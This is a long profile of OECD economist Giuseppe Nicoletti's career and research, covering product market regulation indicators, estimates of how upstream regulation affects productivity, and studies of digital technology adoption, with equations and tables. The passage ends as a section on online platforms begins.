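# Giuseppe Nicoletti: an OECD economist's work on regulation, productivity, digital technology and AI

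## Career, posts and collaborators

Giuseppe Nicoletti is an economist who studies why output per worker differs between countries and firms, and how government rules affect it. From 2004 to 2021 he headed the Structural Policy Analysis Division in the Economics Department of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly rich countries). He is best known for studies of product market regulation (PMR), the rules that affect competition between firms, such as licences, legal monopolies, state ownership and barriers to trade. Since 2024 he has also co-written OECD papers on artificial intelligence.

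Nicoletti's work on AI is closely related to his earlier work on regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a blog post he co-wrote, calls the subject timely because productivity has grown weakly across OECD economies for decades. The longer paper behind the post, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), examines whether the gains of early adopters and the most productive firms will reach everyone else. Nicoletti and his co-authors had asked a similar question about cloud computing and other digital tools, and before that about countries that lagged behind the leaders while protecting their industries from competition.

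The choice of subject was also probably not Nicoletti's alone. The 2024 paper came out of a joint project of the OECD and the Italian Treasury, as did *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), which also served the priorities of Italy's G7 presidency.

### The department and its working papers

The OECD says its Economics Department supplies analysis, international comparisons and country-specific advice to policymakers in more than 100 countries. The department relies on comparison and persuasion because it cannot order governments to act.

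Nicoletti's division compared structural policies across countries and tried to estimate their effects on output, jobs and investment. Structural policies change how an economy works over years, whereas a cut in interest rates affects how much people spend this year. Examples include laws that let supermarkets sell medicines, rules on dismissing workers, the design of business taxes and the terms on which a new telephone company can use an established company's network.

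Much of this research first appeared as working papers. According to the notice at the front of the 2024 AI paper, readers should not treat such papers as "representing the official views of the OECD or of its member countries". The authors are responsible for the opinions, and they publish their preliminary results to get comments. Other people do check the papers before publication. Filippucci and colleagues thank many OECD staff, and the government delegates to a working party of the OECD's Economic Policy Committee, for comments on earlier versions. Some working papers later become journal articles. A study of regulation in industries that supply other industries circulated in four working-paper series in 2010 and came out in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2013.

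Nearly all of Nicoletti's work has several authors, and both AI papers list theirs alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did what.

### Four terms and one example

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Suppose two firms in the same industry each use 1,000 hours of work a week. Firm A produces goods worth €60,000 and firm B goods worth €36,000, so labour productivity is €60 an hour in A and €36 in B.

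The productivity frontier is the most productive country, industry or group of firms, against which economists compare the others. If A is the frontier, B's distance to frontier is €24 an hour, or 40% of A's level.

Some of that gap may simply reflect better equipment. Multifactor productivity (MFP) is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. To work it out, economists often write output as

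$$Y = A \cdot K^{1/3} \cdot L^{2/3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and the multiplier $A$ is MFP. The exponents are a conventional assumption about how much each input contributes. Say firm A has twice as much machinery per hour of work as firm B. Doubling the machinery multiplies output by $2^{1/3}$, about 1.26. But A produces 1.67 times as much as B. Dividing 1.67 by 1.26 leaves about 1.32, so A's MFP is some 32% higher. The equation is silent on what the 32% consists of. It could be better management, better software, a more skilled workforce that the count of hours misses, or an error in measuring the machines.

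Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms and countries. If firm A produces €60 an hour and firm B €36, their average labour productivity is €48. If B copies enough of A's methods to close half the gap, B rises to €48 and the average to €54, a gain of 12.5% without any new invention. A would have to raise its own productivity by 20%, to €72, to produce the same gain alone. Someone worried about slow growth might therefore study the laggards at least as closely as the inventors, and Nicoletti has spent much of his career studying them.

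### Posts up to 2021

Nicoletti holds a PhD in economics from New York University. Earlier in his career he worked as a senior economist at the OECD and at the Italian Antitrust Authority, which enforces competition law. The fullest account of his career, *Giuseppe Nicoletti*, a profile from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University (IEP@BU) in Milan, gives no years for either job. His publications are not a reliable guide to the dates. OECD working papers under his name run from 1988 to 1993 and start again in 2000, but a New York University working paper from 1990 falls within the first run.

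As head of division from 2004 to 2021, Nicoletti supervised research on productivity, digitalisation, finance, labour markets and green growth. According to a profile from that period by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, he also led the department's stream of work on productivity.

In 2015 the Economics Department and the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation created the Global Forum on Productivity, where governments compare research and policies on the productivity slowdown. Nicoletti shared responsibility for creating and managing it. The forum held its first annual conference in Lisbon in July 2016. Papers from the conference filled a special issue of the *International Productivity Monitor*, and Nicoletti co-wrote the editors' overview.

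In 2021 Italy held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Nicoletti coordinated the Economics Department team that supported the presidency, with contributions on online platforms, digitalisation, productivity and intangible assets such as software, data, skills and ways of organising work. The Italian presidency also co-organised the forum's conference in Venice that July. By then Nicoletti had worked on most of the topics that the later AI papers brought together, and he had a link to the Italian government.

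### Posts since 2021

In June 2026, Luiss, a university in Rome, listed Nicoletti as a research fellow of its economics laboratory. In August, IEP@BU still listed him as a non-resident fellow. He is also a member of France's National Productivity Board, according to its July 2026 report.

His work as an OECD consultant is harder to date. The Bocconi profile describes him as supervising a task force for Italy's 2024 G7 presidency and as having recently helped to extend the PMR indicators (the OECD's numerical scores for countries' product market rules) to digital markets. The paper on the global productivity divide, which came out of the G7 work, appeared in December 2025. It is unclear whether the consultancy has continued into 2026.

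The French board is a public advisory body. In 2016 the Council of the European Union recommended that every euro-area country set up a body to monitor productivity and competitiveness, and France founded its board in 2018. Its members are independent economists who serve renewable two-year terms and publish an annual report. *Un monde en mutation* (2025), the board's April 2025 report, already lists Nicoletti as a member. The Conseil national de productivité's next report, *Les nouveaux contours de la productivité française* (2026), concludes that weak diffusion from the best firms to the rest is the main obstacle to French productivity growth, and that invention at the frontier matters less. This is close to the theme of his own research, but it is the collective conclusion of fourteen economists working with staff from several French administrations.

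### How his subjects changed

EconPapers' *Details about Giuseppe Nicoletti*, an online list of his publications from 1988 to 2024, is the best guide to the order in which his interests developed, but it leaves out the AI papers.

He began with public finance. In a 1988 paper, he tested the "debt neutrality hypothesis" on eight OECD countries. According to this hypothesis, when a government borrows to cut taxes, households save the extra money instead of spending it because they expect higher taxes later. In later papers, he examined whether households in Italy and Belgium, which both had high public debt, reacted this way consistently over time. According to Causal Claims, he published a study of ageing populations in four OECD countries with Alan Auerbach, Laurence Kotlikoff and Robert Hagemann in 1989. Auerbach and Kotlikoff were already well known for models that follow successive generations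 through work, saving and retirement.

In 1991 and 1992 Nicoletti worked on GREEN, an OECD model for estimating what it would cost to cut carbon dioxide emissions. GREEN is a general equilibrium model, which divides the world into regions and industries and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in all markets at once. The user adds a carbon tax or an emissions limit, and the model recalculates prices and production. The estimated cost is the difference in output or income between this run and one without the policy. Because the regions trade with one another, the model can also estimate how a policy adopted by one region alone affects the others, and one of the 1992 papers dealt with the global effects of a European carbon tax.

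Two of Nicoletti's smaller pieces from the 1990s look like early steps toward his later work. In 1993 he and Lucrezia Reichlin, who now sits with him on the French board, wrote about trends and cycles in labour productivity in the major OECD economies. His 1996 piece with Goldstein, *Italian privatizations in international perspective*, covered the sale of state companies. State ownership later became one of the things the PMR indicators score.

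Nicoletti's main subject became regulation in 2000. The five working papers listed for that year are all on regulation. One sets out summary indicators, two cover air travel and telecommunications, one deals with the labour market and one with regulatory reform in general. Most of his listed work for more than a decade after that is also on regulation, with some papers on foreign investment, university education and green growth.

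Between 2012 and 2014 he contributed to the OECD's long-term growth scenarios, which extend as far as 2060. Such scenarios typically project the workforce, education, capital and MFP separately for each country, then combine them in an equation like the one above. The results depend most on the assumed speed at which countries behind the frontier catch up. A small change in that speed compounds into a very large difference in income over fifty years, so the results are better read as conditional projections than as forecasts. The scenarios combined his first subject, ageing, with his later one, since population determines the number of workers and policy may affect the speed of catching up.

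Nicoletti's first listed paper on digital technology, from 2018, is about whether firms fail to adopt it because they lack capabilities or incentives. His latest listed paper, from 2024, is about trust, intangible assets and productivity.

Other economists have mostly cited the regulation work. CitEc, a citation index for economics, lists about 4,500 citations to Nicoletti's work. On EconPapers, the 2003 paper *Regulation, Productivity and Growth* is the most cited, with 559 citations for its OECD version alone, while the 2018 digital paper has 44. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because older papers have had longer to collect citations and different versions of a study are counted separately.

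### The main collaborators

Stefano Scarpetta was Nicoletti's main collaborator on the early regulation research. A labour economist who joined the OECD in 1991, he worked with Nicoletti on the first PMR indicators, on labour markets and on the 2003 growth paper. That paper also appeared in a World Bank series, and Scarpetta worked at the World Bank from 2002 to 2006. He later ran the OECD's employment directorate. He has been its chief economist since April 2026 and so heads Nicoletti's old department.

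Alberto Alesina, a Harvard economist who wrote widely on politics and public finance, worked with Nicoletti on a study of regulation and investment that circulated from 2002 and appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2005. Gilbert Cette, a French productivity specialist now at NEOMA Business School, worked with him on the study of upstream industries, which sell inputs such as energy, transport or professional services to downstream industries. Cette is another of his colleagues on the French board.

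Nicoletti worked with younger OECD economists on the digital studies. He and Christina Timiliotis studied why firms adopt digital tools and how adoption affects their productivity. Peter Gal, who had studied how differences among firms add up to national performance, worked on the digital research and later on the 2024 AI paper. Gal was senior economist for the Global Forum on Productivity in 2021.

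Cecilia Jona-Lasinio and Francesco Filippucci are co-authors of both AI papers. Jona-Lasinio, a professor at Luiss Business School, specialises in measuring intangible assets and coordinates the experts on the OECD's joint project with the Italian finance ministry. Her earlier research visibly influenced the 2024 paper, which treats an AI system largely as a bundle of intangibles (skills, software and data) that runs on computing power. Filippucci, an economist in the OECD Economics Department, is the corresponding author of the 2025 paper and has also worked on the OECD's separate estimates of how much AI could add to growth in the G7.

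## Measuring regulation and testing its effect on productivity

To test whether regulation slows productivity growth, economists first have to score laws numerically. Nicoletti, Stefano Scarpetta and Olivier Boylaud did this for OECD countries in 2000, in *Summary Indicators of Product Market Regulation*. Much of Nicoletti's later work depends on these product market regulation (PMR) indicators and on similar scores for single industries.

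### From a law to a score

The indicators start from a questionnaire that governments answer about their own rules. Each answer has a score from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive). For example, on a question about who may run freight trains, a country might score 6 if the law reserves the business for one company, 3 if three companies have licenses, and 0 if the market is open to any firm that meets the safety standards.

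The freight answer and the answers about other industries together form an indicator of legal barriers to entry. That indicator is combined with others into a broader score, and so on up to a single number for the country. The weights come from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few common patterns behind many variables. Suppose countries with many legal barriers also tend to exempt many firms from competition law. The method treats both as signs of one underlying factor and calculates a loading for each, which measures how closely it follows that factor. Each indicator's weight is its squared loading divided by the sum of the squared loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for legal barriers and 0.6 for exemptions (invented figures), the squares are 0.81 and 0.36, so the weights are 69% and 31%. A country that scores 6 on barriers and 2 on exemptions gets a combined score of 4.8.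 If it halves its score on barriers, the combined score falls to 2.7.

These weights depend on how rules vary between countries, not on how much harm they do. A rule that badly damaged growth but existed everywhere would get almost no weight. The OECD has since dropped the factor-analysis weights and rewritten the questionnaire. The index now has two broad parts instead of three: state involvement in business, and barriers to entry for domestic and foreign firms.

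A high score doesn't show that a rule is bad. Nicoletti, Scarpetta and Boylaud scored rules only on how friendly they are to market mechanisms, not on whether they achieve their purpose. The scores also don't capture enforcement well, so a licensing law that inspectors ignore can score the same as one they apply every day. Broad categories can also hide differences within an industry. Roma, Mocetti and Cintolesi, economists at the Bank of Italy, built their own indicator for very narrowly defined activities and found that entry rules differ greatly even within the same industry.

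### Liberalisation and catching up

In *Regulation, productivity and growth*, Nicoletti and Scarpetta (2003) used the new data to ask why the large economies of continental Europe were growing more slowly than the United States. They tracked regulation in manufacturing and service industries across 18 OECD countries over two decades.

They found that every country had liberalised, but that the countries had become less alike in relative terms. This can happen when countries start from different points and reform at different speeds. If one country's score falls from 6 to 5 while another's falls from 4 to 2, both have liberalised, but the ratio between their scores has risen from 1.5 to 2.5. Growth rates in the countries studied had also diverged.

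Nicoletti and Scarpetta used regressions to estimate how multifactor productivity varies with regulation scores when other influences are held constant. Some of their indicators covered the whole economy, including one for privatisation, and others measured how far each industry had opened to new firms. They estimated that privatisation and entry liberalisation both raise productivity in all sectors. In manufacturing, the estimated gain from lower entry barriers was larger the further a country was behind the technology leader.

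Their explanation is that entry barriers may slow the spread of technology, because established firms feel less pressure to modernise and fewer firms enter with advanced methods that others could imitate. Countries far behind the leader have the most to copy, so on this account strict rules did the most damage in industries where Europe had already fallen behind, such as those that make or use information and communication technology (ICT).

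The evidence that privatisation raises productivity is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. An economy-wide indicator has at most one value per country per year, so the estimate relies on the experience of 18 countries, however many industries the data include. Countries that sold state companies in the 1980s and 1990s also often changed other policies at the same time, which makes the effect of privatisation hard to separate.

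Regulation may also affect growth through investment. Alesina, Ardagna and colleagues (2003) found in *Regulation and Investment* that investment tends to be lower where product market regulation is stricter, especially where it limits entry. In their model, entry barriers keep the number of firms low and prices well above costs, which gives existing firms less reason to expand.

### When the suppliers are protected

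A furniture maker may face fierce competition and still suffer from rules that protect its suppliers. Suppose it could spend €100,000 on a new production system that would bring in €150,000, but it depends on a haulier with a legal monopoly. The haulier can raise its charges once the money starts to come in. If the increase takes €60,000, the furniture maker is left with €90,000 and loses €10,000 on the investment. If it expects this, it won't buy the system.

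Nicoletti and four co-authors tested this idea in *Do Product Market Regulations in Upstream Sectors Curb Productivity Growth?* (Bourlès, Cette and colleagues, 2013). They also describe a second way upstream rules could do harm. New firms need shops and transport to reach customers, so licensing rules in those industries can keep competitors out of downstream markets that have no entry barriers of their own. The study estimates the combined effect of the two mechanisms, which it can't separate, using 4,629 observations on 20 industries in 15 countries between 1984 and 2007.

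The upstream industries are energy, transport, communications, retail distribution, professional services and banking. For each downstream industry, Bourlès and colleagues calculated a regulatory burden, REG:

$$REG_{cs,t} = \sum_{j \neq s} NMR_{cj,t} \cdot w_{js}$$

Here $NMR_{cj,t}$ is the regulation score of upstream industry $j$ in country $c$ and year $t$, and $w_{js}$ is the amount of $j$'s output that industry $s$ needs, directly and indirectly, for each unit it produces. REG is on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the sample its average is about 0.15 and its maximum is 0.348.

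Suppose the freight rule accounts for a quarter of the transport score, and a country goes from one legal monopoly to open entry. The transport score falls by a quarter of the full scale. For a chemicals industry that needs 4 cents of transport for each euro of output, REG falls by 0.25 × 0.04, or 0.01. For an industry that uses hardly any transport, REG barely changes. The study uses this difference to test whether upstream rules matter. If they do, they should hold back heavy users more than light users in the same country and year.

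The growth equation is

$$\Delta mfp_{cs,t} = \beta_1 \Delta mfp_{Fs,t} + \beta_2\, gap_{cs,t-1} + \beta_3 REG_{cs,t-1} + \beta_4 (REG_{cs,t-1} \times gap_{cs,t-1}) + \gamma_s + \gamma_{c,t} + \varepsilon_{cs,t}$$

Lower-case $mfp$ is the logarithm of MFP, so $\Delta mfp$ is roughly MFP's growth rate. $F$ denotes the most productive country in the industry, and the $gap$ is the leader's $mfp$ minus the follower's. The term $\gamma_s$ controls for anything constant within an industry, and $\gamma_{c,t}$ controls for anything common to all of a country's industries in a given year, such as a recession. The last term is random error.

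For 1985–2007 the estimates are $\beta_1 = 0.114$, $\beta_2 = 0.041$, $\beta_3 = -0.067$ and $\beta_4 = 0.240$. The first two describe how followers catch up with the leader. If the leader's MFP grows by 2%, that alone adds about 0.23 percentage points to a follower's MFP growth, and followers further behind the leader grow faster.

The other two give the effect of regulation. Bourlès and colleagues measured both REG and the gap as deviations from their sample means, and the mean gap was 0.47. For an industry with 90% of the leader's MFP, the gap is about 0.10, which is 0.37 below the mean. The effect of REG is therefore

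$$-0.067 + 0.240 \times (-0.37) = -0.156$$

A cut in REG of 0.05, a third of the average burden, would add 0.156 × 0.05 = 0.0078, or about 0.8 percentage points, to the industry's annual MFP growth. The same cut has very different effects at other distances from the frontier:

| Gap | MFP as a share of the leader's | Change in annual MFP growth if REG falls by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | +0.8 points |
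| 0.47 | 63% | +0.3 points |
| 0.75 | 47% | 0.0 points |
| 1.00 | 37% | −0.3 points |

The lower rows are much less certain than the top one. Even at the average gap, the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bourlès and colleagues estimate a negative effect of regulation for 87% of their observations, but the effect is statistically significant for only 48%, all relatively close to the frontier.

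The estimated effect of upstream regulation also changed over time. Between 1985 and 1994, it was positive for 63% of observations, though significantly so for only 17%. Between 1995 and 2007, it was negative for 99% and significant for 73%. Bourlès and colleagues suggest that globalisation and ICT forced firms to reorganise around computers to keep their customers, so it mattered more when suppliers took part of the gains from doing so. This is plausible, but they present it as an interpretation that needs further work.

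They used the later, stronger estimates to simulate what would happen if each country had adopted in 2000 the lightest regulation that existed in each upstream industry in 2007, defined as the average of the three lowest scores in the sample. MFP growth rises by nearly 1% a year on average over the medium term. By 2007, MFP is about 7.5% higher than without the reform, with gains ranging from 2.9% in Denmark to 12.8% in Belgium. Italy gains 11.4%, France 7.0% and the United States 5.1%. Greece had the most to deregulate but gains only 8.4%, because its industries were far from the frontier, where deregulation has less effect in the model.

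No government is likely to do all this in a single year. Bourlès and colleagues call the scenario "extremely drastic" and say readers should discount its policy implications accordingly.

### Who gains most, leaders or laggards?

In 2003 Nicoletti found that liberalisation helps productivity most far from the frontier, but in 2013 he and his co-authors found that regulation does the most harm close to it. In the equation above, the earlier result for manufacturing corresponds to a negative $\beta_4$, while the later paper has a positive one.

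The difference in period doesn't explain this. In the 2013 estimates, $\beta_4$ is positive in both periods, and it is larger for 1985–1994 (0.375), which overlaps with the earlier study, than for 1995–2007 (0.132).

The studies more likely measured the effects of different rules. Bourlès and colleagues note that Nicoletti and Scarpetta did not separate competition in upstream industries from competition downstream. Barriers to entry into an industry keep out firms that might bring in foreign technology, and a technologically backward industry has the most to learn from such firms. Protection for suppliers instead reduces the reward for improving. That could matter most to firms in close competition, where a small improvement can decide who wins the customer.

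Arnold, Nicoletti and Scarpetta (2008), in *Regulation, Allocative Efficiency and Productivity in OECD Countries*, set out the theory behind this second argument. More competition gives a firm a reason to innovate to escape its rivals. But a firm far behind may decide that it can't catch up and stop trying, and competition also reduces the profit that an innovator can expect. Together these effects can produce a hump-shaped relationship, in which innovation is lower when there is too little competition or too much.

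Arnold and colleagues studied individual firms and found that restrictive service regulation slows productivity growth in industries that use ICT heavily. The effect is strongest in firms that are catching up and are already fairly close to international best practice. This is consistent with the 2013 result, which also concerns services that other industries buy.

Nicoletti and Scarpetta used economy-wide indicators, so part of their evidence comes from differences between countries. Bourlès and colleagues removed those differences with the country-year terms and compared industries within a country. They were surprised to find no significant effect when they added measures of regulation in the downstream industries themselves. They think the country-year terms probably absorbed the effect, because governments tend to liberalise many industries at once. If so, the 2013 method is badly suited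 to checking the 2003 finding.

So the results do not strictly conflict, but the explanation that reconciles them came after the results were known. A proper test would estimate the effects of both kinds of rule at different distances from the frontier, using reforms that changed one kind but not the other.

Other economists doubt that deregulation encourages innovation near the frontier at all. In a 2016 *Research Policy* article, "Product market regulation, innovation, and productivity", Bruno Amable, Ivan Ledezma and Stéphane Robin reported industry-level estimates for OECD countries that did not support the claim that product market regulation holds back innovation near the frontier. Their result is possible in theory because firms can use profits protected from competition to pay for research.

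Cette, Jimmy Lopez and Jacques Mairesse, who had all worked on the 2013 paper, published contrary evidence in 2017. They estimated how upstream regulation affects spending on research and on ICT, and how each of these affects productivity. They found that stricter upstream rules reduce both kinds of investment, especially research, and that this explains a good part of the productivity loss but not most of it. The dispute remains hard to settle because both sides rely on data from a limited number of OECD countries, and modest changes in the measure of innovation or the form of the equation can change the results a lot.

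### Does regulation cause the slower growth?

Regulation and productivity can be correlated for reasons other than regulation's effect on productivity. Slow-growing industries may lobby for protection, for example, in which case weak productivity causes the regulation. A government that opens up its markets may also improve its schools or courts, which could raise productivity too.

Bourlès and colleagues measured rules instead of profit margins or market shares, because high productivity may itself raise a firm's margins and market share. They used American data for every country to calculate how much each industry depends on upstream suppliers, so that a country's own regulations could not distort the weights. The results held when they left the United States out of the sample.

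They also considered lobbying by the customers of regulated industries. If slow-growing downstream industries persuaded the government to deregulate their suppliers, light regulation would coincide with slow growth, and the study would understate the harm from strict rules. They therefore argue that their estimate is, at worst, a lower bound.

That argument covers only one kind of bias. A government might open its telephone market and subsidise broadband for business in the same year. Industries that rely heavily on communications would grow faster for both reasons, and the estimated effect of deregulation would include the effect of the subsidy. The country-year terms don't remove this bias, because the subsidy benefits some industries more than others. Bourlès and colleagues say that their estimates may partly reflect omitted factors of this kind.

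The simulation also relies on sparse data for retail trade and professional services, where it predicts the largest gains from reform. Regulation scores for these industries exist only for 1998, 2003 and 2007, and banking has a score only for 2003. Most of the changes over time come from energy, transport and communications, which have scores going back to 1975. The equation assumes that a given regulatory burden has the same effect whichever upstream industry it comes from. The predicted gains from reforming retail and professional services are therefore less reliable than the finding that upstream regulation matters.

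The wider literature mostly agrees with Nicoletti and his co-authors. *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Growth* (Broughel and Hahn, 2020) surveys 25 peer-reviewed cross-country studies, most of which associate economic regulation with lower growth or productivity. But 17 of the 25 use at least one OECD index, so any systematic flaw in the scores would affect many of the studies, and their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be. The survey covers rules on prices, entry and employment, and its conclusions don't carry over to pollution limits or safety standards in general.

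Studies within one country avoid some of these problems, since all firms share the same courts, schools and national government. In *Productivity and entry regulation* (2024), Roma, Mocetti and Cintolesi used data on all Italian firms and a series of reforms that eased entry into some activities but not others. They estimate that the liberalisations of 2005–2019 raised labour productivity by 3 to 8 percentage points in the affected sectors. More firms entered and prices fell, as one would expect if competition had increased. Politicians chose which sectors to open, so the reforms were not random, but the study makes it harder to attribute the whole relationship to differences between countries. It supports the 2003 claim that opening an industry raises productivity in that industry, but the 2013 claim about the industry's customers needs separate evidence.

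## Why digital technologies spread unevenly among firms

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow asked why innovation was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists returned to his question in the 2010s. By 2016 nearly every European firm with at least ten employees had broadband and could rent computing power over it, yet labour productivity had been growing more slowly across the OECD since the late 1990s.

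One possible answer is that many firms made little use of the new tools. *Going digital* (Andrews, Nicoletti and Timiliotis, 2018) cites an estimate that lagging firms were catching up with the frontier about a third more slowly than in the late 1990s. In 2016 about 60% of Finnish firms used cloud computing, against 18% of Polish ones, and only about 12% of firms in the average country analysed big data. Research on older inventions shows a similar pattern. The telegraph took 45 years on average to spread across countries and the mobile phone only 15, but mobile phone use came to vary more between countries than early telephone use had.

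### Capabilities and incentives

Andrews and colleagues tried to explain these differences with data on 25 industries in 24 European countries and Turkey. The OECD also issued the study as a working paper, *Digital technology diffusion*. The data come from a Eurostat survey of firms with at least ten employees, averaged over 2010–16, and cover three kinds of technology:

- Cloud computing lets a firm rent storage, software and processing power instead of buying its own machines. The study counts demanding uses, such as running accounting software, separately as "complex" cloud computing.
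- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts orders, stock, accounts and staff records into one shared system.
- Customer relationship management (CRM) software keeps track of a firm's dealings with its customers.

A wholesaler that buys an ERP system wastes its money if its managers can't reorganise the warehouse around the system or its staff can't use it. Andrews and colleagues call this a lack of capabilities. A well-run wholesaler may still lack the incentive to buy one if no rival can enter its market or if dismissal rules make it too expensive to change the workforce.

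Testing this across countries is hard because management and dismissal rules are measured once per country, and the 25 countries differ in many other ways. Andrews and colleagues therefore used a method that Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales introduced in 1998, which compares industries that should be more sensitive to a given factor with industries that should be less sensitive to it. Good management, for example, should matter more in industries that employ many graduates.

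With invented numbers, say that 50% of firms in a graduate-heavy industry use cloud computing in a well-managed country, and 30% in an industry with few graduates. In a badly managed country the figures are 35% and 25%. The gap between the industries is 20 points in one country and 10 in the other, and the method attributes the extra 10 points to management. Anything that raises adoption equally in all of a country's industries cancels out. In symbols,

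$$Adopt_{sc} = \beta_1 BB_{sc} + \beta_2 (Pol_c \times Exp_s) + \delta_c + \delta_s + \varepsilon_{sc}$$

where $Adopt_{sc}$ is the share of firms in industry $s$ and country $c$ that use the technology, $BB_{sc}$ is the share with fast broadband, $Pol_c$ is the national factor and $Exp_s$ is the industry's sensitivity to it. The $\delta$ terms absorb whatever is constant within a country or an industry. Andrews and colleagues measured sensitivity with American data, for the same reason as in the 2013 study of upstream regulation.

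Their main estimates compare industries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of sensitivity:

| National change | Sensitive industries | Extra rise in adoption there |
|---|---|---|
| Modern management practices, from Greek to Danish levels | Many graduates | 8–10 points (cloud) |
| Training of low-skilled workers, from Greek to Danish levels | Many graduates | About 7 points (cloud, CRM) |
| Venture capital, from Czech to Danish levels | Dependent on outside finance | About 8 points (complex cloud) |
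| Red tape for start-ups, from Turkish to Dutch levels | Many firms opening and closing | 3–4 points (cloud) |
| Dismissal rules, from Portuguese to British levels | Many firms opening and closing | 3–5 points (several technologies) |

Each row of the table represents a move from one of the worst performers in the sample to one of the best. Countries differ far more in management than in start-up rules, so the table doesn't show that management matters two or three times as much as red tape. The management row implies a fourfold increase in the share of workers covered by modern practices, which would take years, whereas a government can cut paperwork fairly quickly.

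Capabilities and incentives also seem to reinforce each other. The estimated effect of better management on cloud adoption is three times as large in countries with little red tape for start-ups as in countries with a lot of it.

ERP doesn't fit the theory well. Andrews and colleagues describe it as complex software that needs strong management and trained staff, but found no clear link between ERP adoption and any of their measures of capability. One reason may be that ERP systems are bought mostly by large firms, which may have the necessary skills in any country.

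The study also uses one average per industry and country, so it does not track changes over time. Denmark is the model country for management, training and venture capital, so it is hard to know which of the three helps its firms adopt digital technologies. When Andrews and colleagues included venture capital alongside the capability measures, many of those measures lost statistical significance, though the sample also shrank. The abstract of the journal version, *Digital technology diffusion* (2020), says only that weak management, poor skills and restrictive policies "are associated with" lower adoption, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

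### Did adoption pay off?

Gal, Nicoletti and colleagues (2019), in *Digitalisation and productivity*, examined how adopting digital technologies affects a firm's multifactor productivity (MFP). They had the accounts of individual companies but no record of which technologies each company used, so they gave every firm the adoption rate of its industry in its country. If 40% of Italian furniture makers use CRM software, every Italian furniture maker in the data gets a value of 40%, even those that don't use it. The data cover 20 countries and 22 industries in 2010–15, with about 1.5 million yearly observations of firms.

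The equation resembles the one for upstream regulation, with firms in place of industries:

$$\Delta mfp_{f,t} = \alpha_1 \Delta mfp_{F,t} + \alpha_2\, gap_{f,t-1} + \beta D_{sc} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{f,t}$$

Here $F$ is the frontier, the average of the most productive 5% of firms in the industry across all the countries, and $D_{sc}$ is the adoption rate as a fraction. For high-speed broadband, $\beta$ is 0.143. A ten-point rise in adoption, say from 30% to 40% of firms, is associated with about 1.4 percentage points of extra MFP growth a year in the average firm (0.143 × 0.10 = 0.0143).

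The gains don't simply add up, because a firm that moves closer to the frontier has less left to copy. With $\alpha_2$ at 0.104, it loses about a tenth of its accumulated gain each year. After five years its MFP is higher by

$$1.43 \times \frac{1 - 0.896^5}{0.104} \approx 5.8\%$$

and not by the 7% that five full gains would give. For cloud computing the figures are 0.9 points a year and 3.5% after five years.

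These effects are suspiciously large. MFP in the average firm in the data grew by only about 1% a year, so a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of firms with fast broadband would more than double the industry's MFP growth. Gal and colleagues say their estimates include the gains from the reorganisation that usually comes with new technology. The estimates may also include the effects of other things that well-run industries do.

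Firms closer to the frontier generally gained more than the rest. The table shows the extra annual MFP growth, in percentage points, that goes with a ten-point rise in adoption:

| Technology | Average firm | Least productive quarter | Most productive quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed broadband | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| CRM | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| ERP | 1.0 | No clear effect | 1.1 |
| Cloud computing | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

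Gal and colleagues left the best 5% of firms, the frontier, out of the estimates, so the top quarter does not include them. The results therefore show that good firms gained more than weak ones, but not how much frontier firms gained.

Cloud computing is the exception, probably because a firm can rent it without building much else to support it. It helped the smallest firms most, while ERP helped the largest. Skills seem to explain part of the pattern for the other technologies. The gain from broadband was more than a quarter smaller in industries short of skilled workers than in those with low shortages, and shortages hurt the less productive firms most.

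Gal and colleagues roughly estimated how much the spread of five digital technologies widened the productivity gap between firms. In 2010–15 the gap between the most and least productive quarters of firms grew by 0.64 percentage points a year, and the technologies' spread could account for 0.28 to 0.35 points of that. This is about half, but it is a guess at the order of magnitude because it depends on assumptions about how many firms used the technologies in 2010. They had no figures for cloud computing that year and assumed that no firm used it, and for broadband they tried starting points of zero and 20%.

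This only partly solves Solow's puzzle. Gal and colleagues think productivity would have grown even more slowly without digital tools, and faster if every firm had used them as well as the best firms did. They do not claim that uneven adoption caused the slowdown that began in the mid-2000s.

### What the design cannot prove

The study doesn't show which firms adopted a technology, so it can't separate the benefit of using the technology from the benefit of having suppliers and competitors that use it. It also can't explain why productive firms gained more. They may have benefited more from the same software, or they may have been more likely to buy it.

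Causation could also run the other way, since firms that are doing well can afford new systems. Using an industry's average adoption rate rather than a single firm's decision reduces this problem, because one firm hardly affects the average. Gal and colleagues also got similar results using earlier adoption rates, but they had enough data to do this only for ERP.

The 2018 study makes it harder to tell how much digital tools themselves raise productivity. If good management both leads firms to adopt the tools and raises productivity directly, productivity would grow faster in industries with high adoption even if the tools had no effect. Gal and colleagues added controls for skill shortages and upstream regulation, and the results barely changed, but they had no direct measure of how well each firm was managed.

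Later OECD work on AI has the advantage of observing which firms use the technology. In 2023 Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli compared official surveys of firms in 11 countries and found that AI was more common in large firms and that its users tended to be more productive. Much of the productivity difference seemed to come from things the users already had, such as staff with computing skills, fast connections and other digital tools. This fits the capabilities explanation, but it also suggests that Gal and colleagues may have attributed to software some of the productivity that came from firms' existing strengths.

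### Online platforms and traditional firms

An online marketplace provides a small shop with delivery, payment and advertising services that it could not have set up alone. Platforms might therefore help the kind of firm that gained little from ERP software, though they might also take its customers.

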